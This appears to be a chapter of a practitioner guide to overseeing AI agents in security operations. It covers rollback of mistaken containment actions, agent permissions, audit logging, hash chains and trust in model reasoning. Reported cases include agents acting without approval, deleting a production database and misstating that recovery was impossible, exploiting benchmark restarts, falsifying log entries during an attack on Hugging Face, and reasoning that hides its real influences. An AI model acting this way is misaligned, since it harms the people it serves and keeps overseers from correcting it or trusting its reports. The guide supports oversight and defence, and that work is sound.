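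Each permission should have an expiry date. A named person can renew it after reviewing the agent's record, the current model and any changes to the systems the agent affects. If nobody renews it, the agent should go back to asking for approval. Permissions should expire during working hours, after a warning, so that the night shift doesn't first learn of the change during an attack.

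## How is a wrong action undone?

After an agent isolates the wrong server, the team has to reconnect the server and repair anything else the agent did to other systems. It may also have to return the agent to an earlier version, such as last week's model or prompt, so that the mistake doesn't recur. This is a separate task because restoring the agent doesn't reverse its past actions. If the agent is still running, it may isolate the server again, so the team should suspend the agent's authority over that server before starting repairs.

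*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on revising an agent's work while the agent is running, makes a similar distinction. Software can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse changes to the outside world.

### Four ways to repair other systems

An exact reversal is a command that cancels an earlier one. For example, an analyst can release an isolated laptop or re-enable a disabled account. This works well when the agent changed one setting and nobody has since changed anything that depends on it.

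A snapshot is a saved copy of an earlier state. It helps when the agent changed many things, or when nobody knows exactly what it changed. But restoring a snapshot also discards legitimate work done since it was taken. If a team restores an order database at 3 a.m. from a midnight snapshot, it loses three hours of orders. The snapshot may also contain malware that an intruder planted before midnight.

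Good tools save a copy before a destructive step. In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest keeping a local copy of an email before an agent deletes it. *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repairs cloud services, moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025).

A compensating action repairs the effects of an action that no command can reverse exactly. If an agent revokes a server's credential, an administrator can issue a new one and install it. If the agent warns a customer about a breach that never happened, someone can send a correction.

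The fourth method is a time limit. A block ends automatically unless someone renews it, so a wrong block is undone even if nobody notices the mistake. If an agent wrongly blocks a supplier's address at six on Friday evening, a one-hour limit ends the block at seven. Without the limit, the block would last 62 hours if nobody checked until eight on Monday morning.

The security product should run the timer, because a timer inside the agent may stop when someone halts the agent. Renewing a block should require new evidence or a person's decision. Otherwise, the agent could renew its mistake every hour. Correct blocks also expire, so the system should alert an analyst before it reconnects a possible attacker.

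### What nobody can undo

The following illustrative table separates what a team can reverse from what stays lost.

| Action | Can the team reverse it? | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Yes, by releasing it | Working time and missed orders |
| Disable an account | Yes, by enabling it | Whatever its owner couldn't do in the meantime |
| End a session | No, but the user can log in again | Unsaved work |
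| Revoke a credential | Usually not, but an administrator can issue a new one | Service until every system has the new credential |
| Quarantine a message | Yes, until the saved copy expires | Time |
| Delete evidence | Only if another copy exists | Anything that no copy contains |
| Send a message to an outsider | No, but someone can send a correction | Control over who knows its contents |
| Upload a confidential file | No, but the team can request deletion and replace exposed passwords | Confidentiality |

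*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes labelling each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions. Many SOC actions are partially compensable, because an analyst can restore the setting but can't recover the lost time.

The label "reversible" or "irreversible" can mislead on its own. *SENTINEL-RL* lists cutting a session as reversible and disconnecting a computer as irreversible, which is nearly the opposite of the table above. The paper may be counting the lost service as part of the disconnection, but it doesn't explain the difference. A SOC should therefore add the command that reverses each action to its record of restoration times and losses.

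The agent also needs permission to run the reversing command. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym-booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The notice doesn't include the reason, but the case shows that an agent may be unable to undo its own action. A SOC agent could have permission to remove a user from a group but not to add one. The external check should therefore confirm that someone can run the reversal before it allows the action.

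### Rolling back three linked actions

Kang and colleagues' Scenario A, the file migration that looked like ransomware, involves three actions that affect one another. Suppose an agent takes all three against an order server, ORD-02. At 02:14 it isolates the server, ends its sessions and disables the service account that the server uses to reach its database. At 03:20 an analyst discovers that an approved migration was renaming the files.

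The gateway that carries out the agent's commands should have saved the state before the first action. A record made after a server was isolated might show no connections or sessions, which would be useless for recovery. The analyst compares the saved state with the agent's changes and any changes other people have made since.

| Item | State before 02:14 | Agent's change | Later change by someone else | Correct repair |
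|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Connected to the old segment | Isolated the server | At 02:50 an engineer assigned it to a new segment | End the isolation and keep the new segment |
| Sessions | Twelve open, including the migration | Ended all twelve | Two users logged in to a standby server | Restart the migration and ask the other users to log in |
| Service account | Enabled, with permission to edit payment records | Disabled the account | At 03:05 an administrator removed that permission | Enable the account without the permission |

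The rollback should change only the fields that the agent changed. Copying the whole saved account record over the current one would re-enable the account, but it would also restore the account's permission to edit payment records. That would undo the administrator's correction, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Comparing fields doesn't catch every conflict. Suppose the identity team learns at 03:10 that the account's password has appeared in public code. The team wants the account disabled, sees that it already is, and changes nothing. The rollback software finds no later change and re-enables the account, so anyone who copied the password can use it.

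To prevent this, the system can store each restriction as a separate hold with an owner and a reason. The identity team would add its own hold even though the account was already disabled. Rolling back the agent's action would remove only the agent's hold, and the account would stay disabled until the identity team removed its own.

The order of the repairs also matters. Simply reversing the agent's sequence would enable the account, restore the sessions and then reconnect the server. The second step would fail because the sessions need the network. A safer sequence is:

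1. Keep ORD-02 isolated, preserve the evidence and confirm that there is no threat. The analyst compares the renamed files with the migration's file list, speaks to its owner and scans the server through the security console.
2. Give the service account a new password and install it through the console. Once the identity team agrees, remove any remaining holds and enable the account with its current permissions.
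3. Reconnect ORD-02 to its database only, then place a test order.
4. Restore the other connections, restart the migration from the last completed file and let users log in.
5. Watch the server for an agreed period, with someone ready to isolate it again.

The agent may have been partly right. The migration could be genuine while an intruder uses the same account, and the new password would then keep the intruder out. If the analyst can't rule out an attack during the first step, the server should stay isolated, and the team can start a spare order server from a clean image instead.

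The status "released" in the security console shows only that the isolation has ended. A test order shows whether the server, account and database work together. Someone also has to look for transactions that the agent interrupted at 02:14, because a customer may have paid for an order that the database never recorded.

### From database sagas to AI agents

Compensating actions come from database research. An ordinary database transaction either completes every step or leaves no change, and it usually locks the data it uses until it finishes. That works for a transaction lasting milliseconds, but one lasting hours would hold up everyone else. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into a "saga" of shorter ones. Each short transaction, *T*, finishes independently and has a compensating transaction, *C*. If the saga fails after step *j*, the full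 sequence is:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, and then has to cancel the hotel and the flight. The airline may keep a fee, so compensation doesn't necessarily restore the original state. A saga also releases its locks between steps, so other people can see and change the intermediate results. The same problem arose in ORD-02, where an administrator changed the account before the rollback began.

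The programmer of a conventional saga knows its steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps at run time. Perera and colleagues therefore record each tool call before it runs and pair it with a tool that reverses it. After a failure, their software tries the call again or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the paired tools to reverse the completed calls, starting with those that depend on the others. To find the reversing tool for a call, the software checks the called tool's description, then the application developer's definitions, and uses a language model only if both lack one.

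RAC's developers tested it on two benchmarks, one for conversational agents and one for planning and scheduling. They report that on complex problems it was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery led by a language model, both in speed and in the amount of text processed. Three of the paper's four authors work for the software company WSO2. The benchmarks did not involve security, so the results don't show how well RAC would reconnect a server.

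If RAC finds no compensating tool, it assumes that the original tool had no side effects, which would be dangerous in a SOC. It could skip a permanent deletion during a rollback and still report that the rollback had succeeded. STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues, is safer because it refuses any action that has no undo operation.

RAC normally starts a rollback when a tool reports an error. Isolating the wrong server produces no error, because the command does what the agent asked. Developers can add prompts that look for such mistakes, but detection then depends on a language model's judgement again. An analyst who finds a mistake must be able to start the rollback directly.

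### Who writes the undo command?

GoEx, an early runtime for agents by Patil and colleagues, has two ways to undo an action. A language model can write a command that reverses it, or a database or version-control system can return to a saved state. In a database, the first method lets other people keep working, but the model's command may be wrong. The second method gives a stronger guarantee but may keep a transaction open while someone decides whether to accept the result.

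GoEx can test a generated command by running the action and its reversal in an isolated copy and comparing the results. For databases, the language model also creates a small test database. If the model gets the connection between two tables wrong, the action, reversal and test may all contain the same mistake. The paper describes a design and reports no success rate.

GoEx argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than a proposal. Waiting to judge the result is reasonable for a draft document but less so for a production server, because customers lose service in the meantime. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEx instead limits which services the agent can reach.

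Before an action runs, later systems try to establish whether it can be reversed. *POLAR* (2026) uses a structured description of tools and their effects to search for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed call, and blocks the call if its reversibility score is too low. The tested version checks this sequence against the current state but doesn't simulate the full state after the call, so it could miss a call that disables the account the agent would need to reverse it.

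*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a common way to declare how an action can be reversed, and treats disclosed information separately. Such a declaration is useful only if its source is reliable. The paper notes that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, already lets tools carry labels such as "read-only" and "destructive". Under the standard, users should not trust these labels unless they trust whoever supplied them.

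*SENTINEL-RL* requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes. The software attaches the script to the incident ticket, and an analyst can run it with one click. Seeing the script in advance could help the analyst notice a missing step. The paper reports no test of these scripts. Its experiments measured data loading, alert delay, training, detection and the time to a recommendation. The trained part of the system chose only among four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, so it didn't learn to choose containment actions.

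The requirement also can't apply literally to every action. No script can recover wiped data unless someone saved a copy first. Even a script that was correct when written may be out of date by the time an analyst clicks the button. If it restores the whole account record from 02:14, it repeats the mistake in the ORD-02 example. The script should check the current state first and stop if someone else has changed a field it would overwrite.

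### What tests of undo have found

STRATUS provides the best evidence that undo can help an agent, although its task is repairing failed cloud services. It uses separate agents to detect a failure, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo an unsuccessful attempt. The undo agent follows a recorded list of changes backwards and uses no judgement of its own. The system measures severity as:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × service violations + w₃ × lost capacity

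The operator chooses the weights, *w*. After a repair attempt of at most 20 commands, the system compares the new severity with the old one. If severity has not risen, it keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and can try another repair. In one example, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 simulated failures, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

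| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Repeated attempts helped little unless the agent first removed the effects of its earlier mistakes. The difference is large, but 13 problems are a small sample. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight problems, the agent exploited the fact that a restart cleared the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not clear real faults.

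The severity formula needs changes before a SOC can use it. Suppose each weight is 1 and ORD-02 has six alerts. After the agent isolates it, one alert remains, one service has failed and one server is unavailable. Severity falls from six to three, so the system keeps the isolation even though customers can't place orders. The formula would also give a low score to an intruder who triggers few alerts.

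STRATUS assumes that its undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent can make changes at a time. Its lock applies only to its own agents, and a SOC can't stop every engineer from making changes while an agent experiments. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* warns that one agent's rollback may need to be coordinated with other agents' changes. Customers also experience any failures caused by an unsuccessful attempt, even if the system later undoes it.

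*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines a different problem, in which a command succeeds but its confirmation never arrives. The agent sees an error and must decide whether to repeat the command. A payment agent that repeats it may charge a customer twice.

The main experiment used two small open models and 12 tasks, and paired 2,880 runs containing this fault with identical runs without it. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When an agent had succeeded in the normal run, it recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. When agents repeated failed commands, 53.3% of the runs produced a duplicate effect. Limited follow-up tests with newer commercial models also found a gap between normal performance and recovery.

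One remedy is to give each command a unique key so the receiving system can recognise and ignore repeats. Keys raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5%, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from zero to 24.2 percentage points. Only three of the 12 tasks used services that recognised the keys. On those three, agents always recovered and created no duplicates.

These tests measure whether an agent can finish a task after a communication failure, not whether it can reverse a bad decision. They still matter for rollback because a recovery command's confirmation can also get lost. Releasing ORD-02 twice does no harm, but resetting its service account's password twice could leave one password on the server and another in the directory. The recovery software should check the current state before it repeats such a command.

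*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works it coded evaluated rollback of a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed. A SOC needs this kind of rollback because it may discover a mistake after withdrawing the agent's permissions. Recovery should therefore use a separate identity that still has valid permissions.

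### When the usual recovery route fails

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Kang and colleagues use the outage, which was not an AI failure, only as an example of security tools disrupting services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started and could not receive the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file, often in person.

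A SOC agent could create a similar problem by isolating the server that sends recovery commands, or by disabling the accounts of the administrators who operate it. The organisation should keep some administrator accounts, recovery keys and instructions outside the systems that the agent can change. It should also know how quickly its staff can repair computers by hand. If ten people each repair six computers an hour, 400 computers will take nearly seven hours, not counting travel.

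Another incident shows why the team should check recovery options itself. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the application's production database during a freeze on changes, then told him that a rollback would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data.

A language model can be wrong about recovery as easily as about an alert. If a SOC agent reports that deleted messages are unrecoverable, or that it has restored everything, an administrator should check the mail system and its backups. The administrator should do this promptly, because some systems keep deleted data for only a limited time.

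### Returning the agent to an earlier version

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests rolling back an AI model when an organisation suspects tampering, poisoned data or unintended changes in its behaviour. But a wrong isolation can also come from a new prompt, a looser policy, a changed tool or a false note in the agent's memory. The team should save the model, prompt, policy, tools and memory together as one tested release, along with the settings that connect them.

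Mixing old and new parts can create further faults. An old prompt may refer to a tool that no longer exists, or the old model may misread a new tool's output. An earlier policy may lack a cap that the organisation added after its last incident. The team may therefore need to restore the old model and prompt but keep the stricter current policy.

*SENTINEL-RL* runs its decision policy as a separate versioned service, so an operator can return to an earlier version by changing one setting. A SOC that rents a model has less control, because the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. The contract should state how long earlier versions will stay available. If no suitable version is available, the organisation can restrict the agent to read-only work while it tests a replacement.

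The agent's memory has to be corrected separately. Suppose an attacker's email leads the agent to save a note saying that ORD-02 is a test server. If the team restores an older model, that model will still read the note, so the team has to remove the note and find other actions that relied on it. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. A search for the false note could then find two more servers that the agent had isolated and nobody had reported.

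The agent also needs accurate information about the repaired environment. If the team restores the agent's context from 02:00 but leaves ORD-02 isolated, the agent may assume that the server is still connected. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, and keeps information about the failed attempt for the next one. In a live SOC, having the agent reread the current state is safer, since other people have kept working and may have changed it.

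The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking the integrity and expected behaviour of the model and its data before the agent resumes work. Besides running the usual tests on old cases, the team should replay the alert that triggered the mistake. If the restored version also tries to isolate ORD-02, the rollback has not removed the cause.

### Rollback drills and recovery time

A written rollback plan may fail because a password has expired or an analyst lacks a permission. Kang and colleagues therefore require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action and a documented fallback for every high-impact one. Each playbook must state its starting conditions, expected results, dependencies, required privileges, recovery order and checks.

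Their framework measures Recovery Completion Time, which runs from the start of the rollback until the system reaches a safe state:

recovery time = time of safe restoration − time rollback began

Suppose the team sets a 15-minute recovery limit for ORD-02. It begins a rollback at 03:20 and finishes testing the service at 03:32, so the recovery takes 12 minutes and meets the limit. But the agent isolated the server at 02:14, so customers lost service for 78 minutes. The organisation should also measure the time from the wrong action to the start of the rollback, because faster recovery commands won't help much if nobody notices the mistake.

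A rollback drill should use a copy of the server and include the problems that make real recoveries difficult. For example, the organizers can change the account's permissions after the agent acts, lose the confirmation of a command or make the usual administrator unavailable. The night shift should run some of the drills, and an analyst who didn't help write the rollback plan should try to follow it. The drill passes only if the service works, legitimate changes remain and a test attacker still can't get in.

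If ten independent rollback drills all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 26%, by the calculation used earlier for clean actions. The team should therefore also keep records from real rollbacks, and repeat the drills after changes to the server, the identity system or the recovery tools.

If a drill fails or exceeds its time limit, Kang and colleagues suspend the agent's authority to take the action automatically until the team has retested the rollback. This makes sense because the organisation granted that authority assuming it could repair a mistake. The drawback is that a person must then approve containment during a real attack. The organisation can limit this by suspending only the affected playbook. A failed server drill needn't stop the agent from isolating ordinary laptops if their rollback still works.

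The retest should include the conditions that caused the failure. If the first test failed because the night analyst lacked permission to enable the service account, a successful drill by a senior administrator at noon is not enough to restore the agent's authority.

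## What must be logged to reconstruct events?

An analyst who reverses a wrong action needs to know exactly what the agent changed. Whoever decides whether the agent keeps its authority also needs to know why it acted. Both need records that let them reconstruct what the agent saw, decided and did, under whose authority it acted, and what changed. A conventional security log might record only "09:40 agent-ir-02 disabled account m.costa". An investigator can't tell from this whether the model misread its evidence, the policy was too loose or an analyst approved the action without reading the request.

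### Seven questions for an investigator

The required fields follow from what an investigator has to find out.

| Question | What to record | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | The full input to the model, including alerts, tool results and notes from memory | The gateway between the agent and the model |
| Which versions ran? | Exact versions of the model, prompt, policy and tools | The gateway and the release register |
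| What did the agent propose? | Action, target, duration, stated confidence and alternatives | The gateway |
| What allowed the action? | The policy rule, or the approver's name and what the approval screen showed | The external check |
| What ran? | The command, the identity that sent it, the time and the response | The gateway that runs the tools |
| What changed? | The state before and after | The system that the agent changed |
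| What followed? | Complaints, reversals and corrections | The service desk and the affected systems |

The log must record the exact input the model received, because the surrounding software may shorten a long email to fit the model's input limit. If the software cut off the last paragraph, an investigator who had only the original email might wrongly conclude that the model ignored that paragraph.

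Version records matter because a supplier can change a model without changing its name. Kang and colleagues propose linking each action to an AI bill of materials, an inventory that gives every model, prompt, policy, plug-in and playbook its own identifier. If a team later discovers that a prompt was faulty, it can find every action that used that prompt. Prompt Risk DB, a website that summarises defences against attacks on AI systems, also recommends logging an agent's installation commands, since a newly installed tool can change how the agent behaves.

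The log should also cover actions that didn't happen. Fatouros and colleagues record every refused request and the limit it would have broken. A run of refusals may be the first sign that someone is manipulating the agent. A decision to close an alert needs as much detail as a decision to disable an account, because if the agent closes an alert about a real attack, the log may be the only evidence of its mistake.

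All these records need accurate times. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires United States federal agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable source. Suppose an analyst approves an action at 09:40 and the agent carries it out at 09:41. If the identity system logs the action and its clock is two minutes slow, it will record the action at 09:39, and the agent will appear to have acted before it had approval.

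### One disabled account, from alert to reversal

This example record covers one mistake. Every entry includes the case number, CASE-731, and its last column identifies the entry that led to it.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Written by | Content | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 09:40:12 | Identity system | Alert: m.costa logged in from a new country | None |
| E2 | 09:40:15 | Model gateway | Sent the alert and 30 days of login history to model 4.2 with prompt 17 | E1 |
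| E3 | 09:40:41 | Model gateway | Model proposed disabling m.costa for one hour, with 91% confidence | E2 |
| E4 | 09:40:42 | External check | Allowed the request under rule 12 of policy 31 | E3 |
| E5 | 09:40:43 | Tool gateway | Sent the command as agent-ir-02 | E4 |
| E6 | 09:40:45 | Identity system | Account changed from enabled to disabled | E5 |
| E7 | 10:05:30 | Service desk | Costa called from a conference, unable to log in | E6 |
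| E8 | 10:12:08 | Tool gateway | Analyst J. Okafor sent a command to enable the account, reversing E5 | E7 |
| E9 | 10:12:10 | Identity system | Account changed from disabled to enabled | E8 |

An investigator can start from Costa's complaint and follow the links back to the alert, or start from the alert and find the reversal. Timestamps alone wouldn't be enough, because a second agent might have been working on the same account that morning.

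The input in E2 contained no travel information, so the agent could not take the conference into account. Connecting the travel calendar is therefore more promising than replacing the model. The times also show that Costa lost access for about 31 minutes, nearly 25 of which passed before she called. Automatically asking her whether the login was hers could have shortened the wait.

If the service desk discovers that it wrote down the wrong time for the call, it should add a correction that refers to E7. Fatouros and colleagues handle corrections this way because editing the original entry would hide what people believed when they made their decisions.

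### When one agent delegates to another

The record is harder to follow when several agents share the work. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes an error in a payment that passes through planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent has a limited role and its own log, so nobody can easily tell where the error began. Agents may also start sub-agents without their operators' knowledge.

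In the Costa case, a triage agent might have asked agent-ir-02 to contain the account. The record would then need a further entry for the delegation:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| From | triage-agent-01 |
| To | agent-ir-02 |
| Task | Contain m.costa in CASE-731 |
| Permission | Disable one account for up to one hour |
| Expires | 09:55 |
| Authority | Rule 12 of policy 31 |

The agencies recommend recording these grants as a chain and giving each one an expiry time. An investigator can then check whether every agent had the authority it passed on. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, every event refers to a "Security Context", a record of the user, role, data and tools that apply to the task. This record can only become narrower as it passes down the chain, as in Fernandez's rule for delegated permissions.

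Each request must include the case number and the grant. The external check should refuse any request that lacks them, because otherwise a sub-agent's actions could appear in the log with no record of what caused them. For tools that run on a supplier's systems, outside the organisation's monitoring, the contract should require the supplier to keep matching records and hand them over quickly after an incident.

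### Shared log formats

Investigators can combine records more easily if every product uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has published conventions for AI systems that define common names for details such as the model, the agent, the tool and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The conventions also treat an agent's run as a trace, a set of linked steps with a shared identifier.

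The project's conventions are still in development, so field names can change between versions. A SOC should record which version each product uses and test its searches after every update. The conventions focus on how the software runs, so a SOC also has to add fields for the policy rule, the approval, the state before the action and the reversal.

Two common settings can leave gaps in the logs even when the format is right. Many tracing systems save money by keeping only a sample of traces. That is reasonable for finding slow software, but it could discard the one trace that explains why an agent disabled an account. OpenTelemetry's conventions also leave out the text of prompts and answers by default, because it may be sensitive. A SOC should keep every trace that leads to an action or a closed alert, and store the prompt and answer text separately under tighter access.

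AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to define a structured log format that includes a trace identifier and the type of operation. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends capturing prompts and outputs and sending them to one central workspace. If an agent uses services from both companies, someone has to match the identifiers in the two sets of logs.

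### How a hash chain reveals changes

An intruder, or an employee who wants to hide a mistake, may try to alter the log. A hash chain makes many alterations detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short value, and even a small change to the text produces a different value. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, || means joining the two together and H is the hash function.

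A toy version can be checked with a calculator. Each entry has a two-digit code, and the starting value is 12. Each hash is the remainder after dividing a number by 97, where the number is the previous hash written in front of the entry's code.

| Entry | Code | Joined number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check allowed the request | 41 | 1241 | 77 |
| The gateway disabled m.costa | 57 | 7757 | 94 |
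| An analyst enabled m.costa | 23 | 9423 | 14 |

Suppose someone changes the account in the second entry to one with the code 58. The joined number becomes 7758 and its hash becomes 95, which changes the third hash to 17. Neither matches the stored values of 94 and 14, so an auditor knows that someone has altered the log. Remainders are too easy to forge, so a real system would use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

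The chain has important limits:

| Problem | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes, removes or reorders an earlier entry | Yes, unless they also recalculate the later hashes |
| Someone rewrites the log and recalculates every hash | Only if an earlier copy of a later hash exists elsewhere |
| Someone removes the last entries | Only if the latest hash exists elsewhere |
| The system never recorded an event | No |
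| A source sent a false entry | No |

If an intruder deletes the third entry in the example, the first two still form a valid chain, and a reader would wrongly conclude that Costa's account was still disabled. An auditor who has the value 14 from a separate system can see that the end of the log is missing. If the SOC copies the latest hash every ten minutes, an intruder could still delete up to ten minutes of recent entries undetected. The copies should be kept on a system that the log's administrators can't change.

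Other records can reveal an event that never reached the log. If the identity system shows a disabled account but the tool gateway shows no command to disable it, either an entry is missing or someone disabled the account by another route. Numbering entries at their source also helps, because a jump from 1041 to 1043 shows that one is missing.

AWS has a storage mode that prevents anyone from altering or deleting a record before a set date. This keeps the evidence available, whereas a hash chain can only show that someone damaged it. Neither method corrects an entry that was false when it was written. Vought requires federal agencies at the third of his four maturity levels to hash their logs regularly, but doesn't require them to link the hashes. If an agency hashes each file separately, someone could remove a whole file together with its hash.

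### Why the agent must not write to its own log

The external check, the gateways and the affected systems should write the records, because they can observe the agent without relying on its own reports. If the agent could write to the log, a mistaken model could record an action that never ran, and a manipulated one could delete the evidence. The joint guidance recommends isolating agents in environments with no write access to logs. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. That would have stopped the update agent in the agencies' earlier scenario from deleting the firewall logs.

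The model's statements can still be useful. The gateway can log them, labeled as model output, so nobody mistakes "I have disabled the account" for confirmation from the identity system.

Kang and colleagues propose sending records to a store that the agent can't rewrite. For serious actions, they recommend a one-way channel such as a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. An intruder who controls the agent then can't reach the log through that channel. But the log can't confirm receipt, so a lost entry may go unnoticed unless entries are numbered.

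A SOC agent could also damage the log without writing to it. An agent with permission to isolate servers might isolate the log server, or disable the account that delivers the records. Its operating envelope should exclude both actions. Logging should continue while someone shuts the agent down, because those minutes may matter most to the investigation.

Attackers can put false information into a log even when the agent can't. Li and colleagues warn that text from attackers can distort logs. For example, an attacker might type a username that contains a line break followed by "09:41 analyst approved request", which could look like a genuine entry in a plain text log. Storing the username in its own field, with the line break marked as part of the text, prevents this. The text may still contain instructions for an AI model, so an agent helping with the investigation should not be able to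 change systems.

### When is the record complete enough?

Kang and colleagues measure Evidence Completeness, the share of required records that are available when an incident occurs:

completeness = required records available / records required

They don't derive their default passing score of 0.95 from real investigations.

Suppose the SOC requires 20 records for the Costa case and has 19. The score is 19/20, or exactly 0.95, so the case passes. But the missing record is E4, the decision by the external check. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether a loose rule allowed the action, which would require a change to the policy, or the command bypassed the check, which may mean that an intruder controls the agent.

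The average gives equal weight to every record and does not show why one is missing. Someone who wants to hide a mistake will delete the decisive record and keep the routine ones. In Scenario A, for example, the file migration passed the evidence check even though Kang and colleagues also found problems with log delivery.

A SOC should therefore require a few records for every action, including the model's input, the versions, the authorisation, the command and the resulting change. If any is missing, the case should fail. The completeness score can then cover the remaining records. The organisation has to settle the list before an incident, because removing a missing record afterwards would raise the score. The score also counts a false record as available, so Kang and colleagues check the hash chain and the timestamps separately.

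A reconstruction drill tests logging better than a count of records does. The team can pick an old action at random and ask someone who wasn't involved to answer the seven questions about it. Fatouros and colleagues propose a target of less than five minutes for investigators to find the cause of a failed task in their test scenarios, but they haven't run the test. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the August 2026 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency includes a tool for checking whether a logging plan works in practice. The agency encourages organisations outside the federal government to use it too.

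### The Hugging Face reconstruction

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to establish what had happened. Although these weren't SOC agents, the investigation shows how much work incomplete records can cause.

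About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. They couldn't read everything themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time.

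Several gaps came from the records. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much broader set on the third visit and revised their findings.

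METR estimated what was still missing by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had produced each one. The investigators concluded that their transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Most transcripts lacked small parts. About 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, though the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They found no case of agents successfully deleting records, but couldn't rule it out.

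An incident in a SOC will usually involve far fewer agents than the one METR investigated. But a timestamp for every action and a link from each message to its sender would have been easy to record while the agents were running, and both took considerable effort to recover later. A SOC that rents its agent may find reconstruction harder if it lacks what METR's investigators had, which was the models' full reasoning and access to OpenAI's researchers.

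### Why replay isn't reconstruction

Reconstruction establishes what the agent did at a particular time, such as 09:40. Replay, which means giving the agent the same alert again after the incident, only shows how it tends to respond, and its response can vary from run to run.

If the team replays the input from E2 in 20 runs and the model proposes disabling the account in 14 of them, the original proposal was probably typical of this model and prompt. If the model never proposes it, that doesn't prove someone tampered with the record, because the true rate could still be up to about 14%, by the calculation used earlier for clean actions.

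A fair replay needs the original model, prompt and tool results. If the agent searches the login records again in December, it will get December's data, so the team should give it the saved results instead. The team should also disconnect the agent's tools, because the replay might otherwise disable Costa's account a second time. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the team can only reconstruct events from the records.

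Replay is most useful for testing a suspected cause. The team can add Costa's travel dates to the input and replay it another 20 times. If the number of proposals falls from 14 to one, the missing dates probably mattered, and connecting the calendar is likely to help.

The external check is easier to replay because it is ordinary software. Given the same request, policy, inventory and count of earlier actions, it should always reach the same decision. If a replay gives a different result, a record is missing or wrong, or the software has changed.

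### How far to trust the model's explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is another output of the model, and it may leave out something that influenced the result. An entry such as "the login looks like a stolen password, so I should disable the account" may therefore be an incomplete explanation of the action.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that an expert favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

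*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports a more favourable result for harder tasks. When a model could use a hint only by working through a difficult calculation, that calculation almost always appeared in its reasoning. Reasoning text may therefore be a better guide to a long investigation than to a quick judgement about one email. Both studies used models from 2025 and neither tested security agents, so their percentages don't apply directly to a SOC.

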